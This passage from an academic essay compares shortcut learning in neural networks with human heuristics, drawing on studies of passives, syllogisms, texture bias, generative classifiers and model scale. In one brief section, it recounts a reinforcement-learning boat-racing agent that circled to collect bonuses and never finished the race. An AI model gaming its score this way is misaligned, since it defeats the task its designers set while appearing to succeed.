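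Ferreira (2003), in *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences*, found that people sometimes misunderstand even sentences with no such trap. People listened to short sentences and named who did the action or who it was done to. They made more mistakes with passive sentences than with active ones, especially when the meaning was implausible, as in "The dog was bitten by the man". Ferreira proposed that listeners use quick heuristics alongside grammar, such as assuming that the first noun names the one who acts, which works for most English sentences.

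BERT made the same kind of mistake when it judged that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". Ferreira's listeners were adults who knew how the passive works, and they got most of the sentences right. So a system can understand a construction and still take a shortcut with it. This refutes the strictest form of the skeptical reading, that any system that takes a shortcut doesn't understand the task.

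The skeptic can still make a weaker argument, that a shortcut makes understanding less likely without ruling it out. In an earlier example, one in ten systems with understanding took the shortcut, as did nine in ten without understanding, so seeing the shortcut lowered the estimate that a system understands from 50 percent to 10 percent. If research on people raised the first figure to three in ten, the estimate would fall only to 25 percent (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9)), so the shortcut would still be evidence against understanding, but weaker evidence.

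People make the same type of error as the networks, but much less often. Ferreira's listeners got a minority of the passives wrong, while the best of a hundred copies of BERT got 96 percent of the misleading passives wrong. We would not say that a person with that error rate understood the passive.

### Logic and belief

People and language models also make similar mistakes in logic. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared them on three tasks in which the subject matter should not affect the answer. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them before.

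In the easiest task, people and models had to work out what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas". They nearly always answered correctly, even when the correct answer contradicted facts about the world. The researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy.

The second task was to judge whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. For example:

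- All students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays.
- All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors.

Both arguments have the same invalid form, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students. People accept the first much more often because its conclusion is believable. In an older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time. In the new experiment, all five models were also more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem.

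Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is a shortcut in the full sense, because it works in daily life, where people mostly hear believable conclusions from reasonable arguments, but fails on tests where a conclusion's believability doesn't match the argument's validity.

The third task was Peter Wason's card problem. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Several of the models also did significantly better with realistic rules. But the large models generally did better than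 people, and their errors followed a different pattern.

Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave a modified Wason task to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models consistently did better than people, but they may have learned the trick from the many textbooks that contain the puzzle. They still made errors like people's on tasks that invite quick judgments about how common something is.

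People and language models can make similar errors for different reasons. A language model learns from text written by people who find believable conclusions convincing, so it could pick up the bias as a pattern in that text. But the shared errors make it hard to treat sensitivity to content as a sign that a system isn't reasoning at all, because by that standard most people aren't reasoning either.

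### When ignoring information helps

The human shortcuts described so far have been lapses, but in *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that heuristics can be better than methods that use all the available information. One of their main examples is the take-the-best rule. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is the national capital. The person stops at the first cue that distinguishes the cities and bases the judgment on it alone. When there are few examples to learn from, this rule often predicts new cases better than statistical methods that weigh every cue.

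The explanation comes from splitting a method's expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because a method cannot represent the true pattern. Variance is how much the method's predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample. Noise is variation that no method can predict. A method that estimates many quantities from few examples has high variance because it fits accidents of its sample.

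Suppose a heuristic has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 10/*n* after *n* examples, while a fuller model has no bias and a variance of 100/*n*. After 20 examples, the heuristic's error (leaving out noise) is 2.5 and the fuller model's is 5. After 100 examples, the errors are 2.1 and 1. The heuristic has the lower error only when there are fewer than 45 examples.

Take-the-best also avoids counting the same evidence twice. If there are only two independent features, it always gives the same answer as the ideal learner, which also follows the more reliable feature when the two disagree. With three, the answers can differ. In the earlier example, the core feature was right 98 percent of the time and the two shortcut features were each right 90 percent of the time. Take-the-best follows the core feature even when both shortcut features disagree with it. This is a mistake if the shortcut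 features are independent, but it is correct if one is a copy of the other.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show that a good learner may ignore features that carry real information, which gives the rational-learner reading some support. But their argument is mainly about generalising from a small sample to more cases of the same kind. A network that detects cows by grass already does well on such cases. It fails when the background changes, and low variance doesn't prevent that. Heuristics also do well because they have little to estimate, whereas Puli and colleagues' model combined a shortcut with memorised noise, which is closer to the opposite of a frugal rule.

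### The cost of thinking

People also have limited time and memory. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, propose scoring a mental strategy by its expected benefit, with a deduction for the time and effort it takes. A person's best strategy is the highest-scoring one that a human brain can carry out, even if a mind without limits would do better.

For instance, suppose that taking the first noun as the one who acts requires no effort and gives the right meaning 90 percent of the time, while a full grammatical analysis requires effort *c* and gives it 99 percent of the time. If a correct interpretation is worth 1, the analysis is worthwhile only when *c* is below 0.09. If it is worth 10, the analysis is worthwhile when *c* is below 0.9. A resource-rational listener should therefore make fewer mistakes about who bit whom when more depends on the answer.

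Without this prediction, one could excuse any mistake by assuming a high enough cost of avoiding it. Defending networks by assuming a suitable prior had the same weakness. To avoid it, Lieder and Griffiths state the costs in advance, test the resulting predictions against behaviour and revise the model when the predictions fail.

This defense is hard to apply to an ordinary image classifier. The classifier carries out the same calculations on every photograph, whether it has learned to use grass or shape, so the shortcut saves no computation when the network answers. A shortcut could save computation during training, because a network may learn it in fewer steps. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks kept the shortcut even with enough examples to learn the core rule. Puzzle-solving language models that write out their reasoning are closer to the human case, because longer reasoning takes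 more computation.

### Dropping a heuristic on request

Someone who takes "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man can usually correct the mistake when asked to think again. The correction shows that the person has another rule available and can tell when it applies, which may be why people are so forgiving of human shortcuts.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, compares a network's shortcut with a similar one taken by people. OpenAI trained a network to play a boat-racing game, and the network learned to steer in tight circles and collect bonuses without ever finishing the race. Critics called this a failure to understand the task. Similarly, some players of *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned them a few points. Buckner observes that we blame the game's designers for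 this and expect them to fix the scoring, rather than concluding that the players misunderstood the game.

Players who exploit a game's score behave like the boat-racing network, but we have other evidence about what the players understand. They can explain what the game is supposed to be about, and they could play it normally if asked. The network had learned only to raise its score, and nothing else in its behaviour suggested that it knew what a race was. Exploiting the score is weak evidence about understanding in both cases, and we judge the players and the network differently because of what else they can do.

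However, people can't always drop a heuristic on request. Wason explained to participants, with examples, that they shouldn't assume the rule also works in reverse, but very few then gave completely correct answers. In another study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, mathematics students and professional mathematicians scored below 50 percent on the abstract version of the task. It would be strange to say that mathematicians don't understand the word "if". So although dropping a shortcut is good evidence of understanding, failing to drop one is weaker evidence that understanding is missing.

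The BERT that failed HANS never had this opportunity. It received two sentences and produced a label, and there was no way to ask it to pay more attention to grammar. We can at least ask a model that follows written instructions, so it would tell us more if that model's answers stayed the same.

### "Feature blindness"

These examples all concern tasks people already knew how to do. Testing whether people and networks pick up the same cues from the same data requires a task that is new to both. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) trained people and a network to sort unfamiliar objects into five categories.

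Each object consisted of 30 to 55 small coloured patches on a white background, arranged in five straight segments. The arrangement of the segments gave the object its shape, and each category had its own shape. In each of four tasks, a second cue also indicated the category:

- a patch of a particular colour at a particular location
- the colour of one segment
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole figure

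Everything else varied from image to image. Twenty-five people took part in each version of a task. They saw each image for one second, chose a category and then learned whether they were right. There were five rounds, each with 60 training images followed by a test without feedback.

The test included four kinds of image. Some had both cues, as in training, some had only the shape, and some had only the second cue, with the segments scattered. In the conflict images, the shape belonged to one category and the second cue to another. Someone who went by shape would do well on every kind except the images without a shape, where random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

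The researchers compared the participants with two models. The first was an ideal inference model, which started without a preference for any cue, counted how often each value of each feature occurred with each category, and combined the evidence using Bayes' rule. The second was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs, which the researchers then trained on 2,000 images of the new objects.

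When shape and the second cue were both perfectly reliable, the ideal model learned both. The network learned something about shape in three of the four tasks but relied more on the second cue. People, by contrast, went by shape in the patch, segment and size tasks, and scored between 20 and 24 percent on images with only the second cue, which is no better than guessing.

In the next version, every training image still had the second cue, but only 80 percent had a meaningful shape. The rest had scattered segments. A person who relied on shape and guessed when there was none could get at most 84 percent of the training images right (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a person who used the second cue could get them all right. The network now relied almost entirely on the second cue, and its accuracy on images with only a shape fell close to chance in most of the tasks. People still relied on shape. They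 scored between 18 and 24 percent on images with only the patch, segment or size cue, so they showed no sign of having learned the most reliable cue.

The colour of the whole figure was an exception. When both cues were perfectly reliable, 12 of the 25 participants relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When shape became less reliable, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. People may have been responding to the change in reliability, although with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Hardly anyone used both cues, though that would have been the best policy.

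Shape may have distracted people from the other cues. To check this, Malhotra and colleagues removed shape from the training images and tested ten people per cue. In a further experiment, they told new participants which cue to look for, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. The table gives the results for people.

| Second cue | Shape in 80% of training images | No shape | No shape, and told the cue |
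|---|---|---|---|
| Location and colour of one patch | at chance | 17% (chance) | at chance |
| Colour of one segment | at chance | 21% (chance) | at chance |
| Average patch size | at chance | 52% | above chance |
| Colour of the whole figure | used by 18 of 25 people | 99% | not tested |

The network learned all four cues when there was no shape to use, but people could not learn to use a patch or a segment even when they knew what to look for. People could see the patches, though. In a pilot study, they remembered the position of a highlighted patch to within about a quarter of its width.

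Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the problem was memory. To learn which segment colour goes with a category, a person might have to remember five colours from each image and compare them across many images. They also suggest that people use only one cue because learning a second takes more effort than it is worth, which is close to a resource-rational explanation. But extra time and money should then have made the patch and segment cues more worth learning, and people still didn't learn them. For those two cues, the failure seems to reflect limited capacity more than a choice about effort.

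### People don't use every signal

The participants in this experiment ignored a cue that was right every time and used one that was missing from a fifth of the images. Some couldn't use the perfect cue even when it was the only one. Defenders of networks often rely on the claim that any learner exploits whatever signal is there, which is false of people, though it may be nearly true of networks.

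In this respect, the network followed the data more closely than people did. When the second cue became more reliable, the network relied on it more, while people mostly behaved as before. The network still fell short of the ideal model, which continued to use shape as well. Shape was absent from some of the training images but never misleading, so the network lost useful information by dropping it.

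The comparison with people has limits. The participants saw 300 images once each, while the network trained repeatedly on 2,000 images until its accuracy stopped improving. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched cues with much more training. The ideal model also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the shape, colours and sizes directly, while people and networks had to extract them from an image. Its success shows that the information was present, but doesn't show how easy it was to extract.

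People also came to the experiment after a lifetime in which shape was a good guide to what things are, so their preference for shape could be a sensible prior. To test whether experience alone would produce the same behaviour in a network, the researchers started with a ResNet-50 that had learned to favour shape. The network still preferred the second cue when that cue was more reliable, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last. The bias from past training was therefore much weaker in the network than in people.

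At least part of the human preference for shape seems to come from being unable to learn some of the alternatives. Understanding what objects are might lead people to keep to shape, but it doesn't explain why they failed when there was no shape and someone had told them the answer. A person who can't learn that one patch in a particular place means "category three" can't take that shortcut, however little the person understands. So when people avoid a shortcut that a network takes, this isn't always evidence of human understanding.

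People and networks can also have opposite weaknesses. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) rearranged silhouettes to remove the overall shape but keep small stretches of outline. People's accuracy fell to 28 percent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers kept the overall shape and changed the small details, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects. A test that used only the first change would make people look incompetent, and one that used only the second would make the networks look incompetent.

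### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long described such problems by distinguishing a system's *competence*, its underlying knowledge, from its *performance*, what it actually does (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip despite knowing the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

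Researchers can separate the two by removing obstacles that have nothing to do with the knowledge in question. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies looked at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in knowledge. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught one of them sign language, and he still didn't learn its grammar.

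Firestone recommends the same approach for machines. For example, networks confidently label some abstract patterns as familiar objects, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "none of these". When people had to choose from such a list, they chose the same labels as the networks more often than chance would predict. So the networks' answers seem absurd partly because of the form of the question. That doesn't account for BERT's failure on HANS, because BERT could answer that one sentence didn't imply the other.

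Even a difference that remains after these adjustments may not be permanent. Firestone's main example was judging whether two shapes are the same, which is trivial for people. Nine convolutional networks had scored at or near chance on it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then showed in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that a pretrained ResNet-50 could reach high accuracy on all 23 problems in the same test, using 28,000 training examples for each. People need only a few examples, but they already have years of visual experience, so it is hard to say whether people or the network learned more efficiently.

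Funke and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, which is to overestimate a network's competence because of a high score. They trained a network to tell whether an image contained a closed outline. It scored 99.95 percent, compared with 88 percent for people, and it continued to do well when the outlines became curved. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, whereas people scored about 91 percent with white lines in place of black ones. The network's high scores therefore did not show that it had learned what "closed" means.

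### Unequal tests

The same issue arises with language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence mostly in one direction, readily suspecting that a model with a good score lacks the ability being tested but seldom asking whether a model with a bad score has it.

Millière and Rathkopf's main example concerns sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in such sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen made the conditions more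 equal by putting a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

A few examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so whatever the models did with the examples had to draw on what they had already learned in training. Even if the examples taught the models something new, the people had practised too. The original comparison was therefore poor evidence that the models lacked the grammatical ability.

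*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) is more skeptical. It accepts the distinction for people, because limited working memory explains why nested sentences get steadily harder as the nesting deepens. But it argues that the distinction has little meaning for current language models, because there is no reason to expect that more time or memory would change their answers to such sentences.

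Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment that gives some evidence against a general version of this objection. Researchers could set how many times an experimental model repeated its internal calculations. The model had to decide whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. It favoured the wrong answer after a few repetitions and the right one after more. So extra processing can reveal an ability in at least some models, although this experiment tested common sense rather than nested grammar.

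Explanations of this kind can become excuses. Researchers found that language models did worse at letter-sequence puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models did badly. The reply might be right, but it needs to be tested by giving the models a reliable way to count. If they then improve, counting was the obstacle, and if they don't, the original conclusion becomes more plausible.

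A shortcut also differs from most of these obstacles. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a failure comes from the parts of a system that explain its normal successes or from other parts that interfere. Exam nerves don't explain why a student usually does well, but a shortcut, by definition, produces correct answers in normal conditions. To the extent that word overlap explained BERT's success on ordinary sentence pairs, the same process caused its success and its failure, and by this standard the failure counts against its competence.

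### An idealised human

Buckner argues more broadly that people judge machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability, a mistake he calls *anthropofabulation*. For instance, he thinks critics undercount children's examples when they say that networks need far more. A child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner estimates that this could amount to tens of thousands of training examples, where we would ordinarily count one.

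*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the complaint to tests of grammar. Researchers may expect a model to be nearly perfect before they say it knows a rule, while treating people's mistakes as slips. A fair comparison would count errors against both models and people, or against neither.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine tests of AI systems, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 percent of the time. On a test of recognising supportive remarks, they agreed 45 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The official answers may be at fault, since many of these questions have no single right answer. Either way, a model that disagreed with 30 percent of the official answers would be doing about as well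 as people, so its score would be no evidence that it understands less than they do.

This criticism applies to arguments for the skeptical reading that assume, without testing people, that they would find a test easy. It doesn't apply to Niven and Kao, who compared BERT with existing human scores on the ordinary argument task. It also doesn't apply to McCoy and colleagues, who tested people on HANS and found that people's mistakes, unlike BERT's, didn't follow the heuristics.

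## Do shortcuts disappear when the data, the objective or the scale changes?

BERT stopped following the word-overlap heuristic when McCoy and colleagues added sentences like those in HANS to its training data. If shortcuts usually go away this easily, they are a poor argument against neural networks in general. But a network can pass the test that exposed its shortcut by learning a different one, so a better score alone doesn't show that it has stopped using shortcuts.

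Researchers can change the training examples, the objective (what the network has to predict) or the scale (the size of the network and the amount of data it learns from).

### A small dose of difficult examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out whether a failure comes from the training data or from the model. They take a network that does well on an ordinary test and badly on a "challenge" test. They train it a little further on challenge examples, as a kind of vaccine, and then repeat both tests. There are three main outcomes:

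- The network now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the network could learn what was missing.
- Neither score changes much. The challenge has probably exposed a weakness in the model itself.
- The score on the ordinary test falls. The challenge examples conflict with the ordinary ones in some way, perhaps because they contain a shortcut of their own.

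Liu and colleagues tried this on ESIM and DA, two of the older networks from the HANS study, after training them on MNLI. One challenge adds "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, which leaves its meaning unchanged. Another adds "and false is not true", which can mislead a network that associates "not" with contradiction. Both networks recovered quickly. ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03 percent of MNLI's size, to close over 90 percent of the gap between its ordinary and challenge scores, and it still did well on the ordinary test.

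Liu and colleagues conclude that these two challenges exploit gaps in the training data that are easy to fill. That seems right, but ESIM may not have learned anything about negation. Every example in the negation challenge contains the same five added words, so a network could recover by learning to ignore that phrase. Testing ESIM with a different irrelevant phrase would show whether it had learned more than that.

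By contrast, further training hardly helped with misspellings such as "ordets" for "orders", even when the researchers gave ESIM access to the individual letters of each word. This suggests that the problem wasn't just that the misspelled words were missing from the network's vocabulary. The extra training was limited, though, so a network might still be able to learn to handle misspellings.

The third outcome occurred with numbers. In one example, Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the network must judge whether he has less than 750. ESIM closed the entire gap after 100 examples and DA after 750, but both did substantially worse on the ordinary test. Liu and colleagues scored over 80 percent on the number challenge with three simple rules. For instance, 35 percent of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those had the label "neutral". The networks had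 probably learned new surface rules, since it would be surprising if a network learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs.

The result was similar on Jia and Liang's reading test, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage. After training on 400 of these examples, a model called BiDAF had closed more than 60 percent of the gap between its scores on ordinary and altered passages, but its score on ordinary passages fell. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model could improve by ignoring the end of the passage.

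A network may therefore recover quickly either because it was already close to having the ability or because the new examples could be solved with a simple rule. A drop in its score on ordinary examples is a sign of a simple rule, since a model that ignores last sentences will miss any answers they contain. But a model could learn to ignore "and false is not true" without any such drop.

### Texture and shape

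Image networks provide a larger test of how new data affects shortcuts. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for the network ResNet-50.

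Texture was a good cue in the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of nine by nine pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. The right category was still among its top five predictions 70 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made texture useless for identifying the category. On these images, the patch network's score fell to 10 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified 81 percent of the conflict pictures by shape, so the same architecture could learn to rely mainly on shape. It was also more accurate on most kinds of image distortion, none of which it had seen in training, though it was less accurate on blurred images.

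The retrained network's first guess was right for only 60.2 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1 percent for the original. Training on both kinds of image narrowed the gap to 1.5 points. More training on ordinary photographs then raised accuracy to 76.7 percent, but such training can also bring back the texture preference. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), a network trained only on repainted images chose texture 79.7 percent of the time after further training on ImageNet.

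Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design did not prevent them from using shape.

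One cause of the bias towards texture is random cropping, which developers usually use to get more variety from the same photographs. Some crops cover as little as 8 percent of the picture, and a small crop of a dog contains plenty of fur but little of the dog's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. With larger random crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, it reached 62.2 percent without any repainting of the images.

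The network with that 62.2 percent preference also recognised more hand-drawn sketches (30.5 percent, up from 22.4), but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent. This looks like a partial structural conflict, where the best in-distribution score requires the shortcut feature. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog with similar shapes, and texture helps to tell them apart. An ideal learner would therefore make some use of texture. (The distorted training images might have lowered the score for other reasons too.)

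Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that there was a texture bias to begin with. In the conflict pictures, the texture taken from another object often fills the background too, and it can include parts of that object's outline. People also answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained.

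When researchers smoothed pictures to reduce texture, a traditionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. But by their own measure the smoothing left about half of the texture, so the 80 percent may make the network look less dependent on texture than it is. The two studies also measure different things, since a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still manage without texture when the shape is intact.

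Changes in training also made a large difference here. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62 percent of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures, more than twice as much as the older version with the same architecture. ConvNeXt V2, a newer network, kept 65 percent. But some networks, including versions of MobileNet and EfficientNet, still depended heavily on local shape. The cues that networks used also varied with the subject. Colour mattered most for medical images, and networks relied more on texture for satellite images. This fits the rational-learner reading, since different cues are useful for different kinds of picture.

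### Modelling the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns to estimate the probability of each label given an image. Once it can do this with one cue, it learns little more from typical examples. When there are two labels, an example's pull on the network's log-odds during training is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label. The pull is 0.5 when the network is undecided. If grass is enough to make the network 99 percent confident that a picture shows a cow, the pull falls to 0.01, and the network learns almost nothing more from that picture about the cow's shape. A picture of a cow on a beach still has a strong pull, but such pictures are rare, and the network may simply memorise them.

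A generative classifier works in the other direction. It learns how probable each image is given a label, so to model pictures of cows it has to account for legs and horns as well as grass. To classify a new picture, it works out how well each label accounts for the picture and uses Bayes' rule:

probability of the label given the input ∝ probability of the input given the label × probability of the label

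Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built classifiers from modern generative models. For text, they put the label in front of each comment and trained a language model to predict the comment word by word. To classify a new comment, they tried each label and chose the one that made the comment most probable. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, and chose the label with which it removed the noise most accurately.

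They compared these classifiers with ordinary ones on five datasets. In the table, "hard test" means accuracy on the worst-performing group, on images from a new hospital, or on the worst-performing region in a later period.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, usual test | Ordinary classifier, hard test | Generative classifier, usual test | Generative classifier, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
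| CelebA (hair colour of celebrities) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on every hard test without being told which cues to avoid. The image models differed in size and architecture as well as in objective, but making the ordinary networks larger didn't help. For text, Li and colleagues also compared models with the same architecture and size, and changing the objective raised accuracy on the worst group from 35.7 to 61.4 percent. A model trained to predict the comment first and then the label reached only 35.4 percent, so the gain came from predicting the text given the label, not from additional training on text prediction.

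They also measured how strongly examples influenced training. In the ordinary text classifier, typical comments soon had almost no influence. In the generative classifier, they kept about as much influence as atypical comments, as the explanation above predicts.

On CivilComments, however, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points on the usual test. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from each class scored 68.9 percent on the worst group, nearly as much as the generative one. Li and colleagues describe the computation needed to run the generative classifier as "currently impractically high". They also trained every model from scratch, which made the ordinary networks look especially weak. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 74.1 percent on the worst Waterbirds group.

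A generative objective shouldn't remove every shortcut, either. If cows and camels are equally common, the log-odds of "cow" are ln *p*(image | cow) − ln *p*(image | camel). When shape and ground are independent given the label, this difference is the sum of a shape term and a ground term, the same terms that the ideal learner adds. If the ground is right 95 percent of the time and shape only 90 percent, a perfect generative classifier also follows the ground when the two conflict. Such a classifier would correct a network's excess reliance on a shortcut but keep the reliance that the evidence justifies.

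Real generative classifiers also have biases. Li and colleagues tested linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, on artificial data with a shortcut that was right 90 percent of the time. When the core feature was almost perfectly reliable, the method needed as few as 16 examples to learn to give the shortcut almost no weight, while an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands. When they made the core feature noisier, so that its sign was right about 95 percent of the time, the generative method did worse than the ordinary classifier on both kinds of test.

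Other changes of objective have achieved less. Hermann and colleagues trained image networks on tasks that don't use category labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. This had only a small effect on the networks' preference for texture, and they still relied on texture most of the time.

### Larger models

Some well-known failures have largely disappeared. GPT-4 correctly handled the misleading word overlap that caused BERT to fail, and DeBERTa solved nearly all of the Winograd pronoun problems that BERT had failed. These models were larger than BERT, but they also differed in architecture and training data, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

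Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, trained several models on the same inference data. On HANS, BERT-large scored 73.8 percent, T5-large scored 77.8, and T5-3B, which is about four times the size of T5-large, scored 78.9. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, the same models scored 42.9, 50.1 and 51.2 percent. Larger models did better, but the gains were modest.

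A change in training helped models of every size tested. Korakakis and colleagues blend the network's internal representation of a typical example with that of an atypical example that has the same label, which makes the shortcut feature less predictive of the label. With this method, BERT-large scored 78.2 percent on HANS, almost as much as the far larger T5-3B scored without it. The method raised T5-3B's score to 84.5 percent.

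Making an image network larger doesn't necessarily remove its shortcuts either. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) tested networks on images filtered to keep only certain frequencies, or patterns that repeat at particular spacings. ResNet-50, which has more capacity than ResNet-18, still relied strongly on such patterns for five of ten classes, including zebras and airliners.

The results of *UNMASK* suggest that pretraining can affect a model's reliance on shortcuts more than its size does. The method uses a language model to propose surface patterns that might be associated with a label, such as the word "never", which raises the odds of "contradiction" in MNLI by a factor of 2.86. It then removes the pattern from a sentence pair without changing how the two sentences relate, and checks whether the trained classifier becomes less confident in the label. BERT relied on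 nine of the ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa, which is similar in size but more extensively pretrained, relied on six. RoBERTa ignored patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used.

On reviews labelled as positive or negative, the same procedure found no patterns that the classifiers relied on. So these networks, like people, left some predictive signals unused. One likely reason is that pretraining had already made a review's meaning easy to extract, so the surface patterns added little. *UNMASK* also found spurious correlations in data for reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. This part of the study examined only the data, so it doesn't show that any reward model uses these correlations.

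Pretraining doesn't prevent every later shortcut, though. The Llama and Qwen models that Gao and colleagues studied still learned the word-overlap heuristics from a small part of MNLI.

### Grammatical form as a shortcut

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models take a less obvious shortcut by inferring a question's topic from its grammatical form. Their opening example is a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

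Researchers trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, to complete facts taken from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence form. They then changed the words or used the sentence form of a different kind of fact. The table gives the share of correct completions.

| Model size | Wording from training | Key words replaced by antonyms | Random words, same form | Paraphrase in a new form | Form borrowed from another subject |
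|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 24% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 40% |

Larger models handled paraphrases much better, but they did no better with a borrowed form. Antonyms changed the sentence's meaning but barely affected accuracy at any model size. Random words reduced accuracy sharply, so the nonsense question about Paris isn't typical of these models.

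The training data made grammatical form useful for predicting the answer. Shaib and colleagues wrote every sentence as a neutral statement that two things are related, so that individual words wouldn't reveal the subject. When a sentence states only that a place is related to something, a reader can't tell which fact about the place should complete it. Apart from the name, the form was the main clue, and an ideal learner would have used it too. The experiment shows that larger models also learn this correlation between form and subject when the data contain it. It provides less evidence about whether they misunderstand clear questions.

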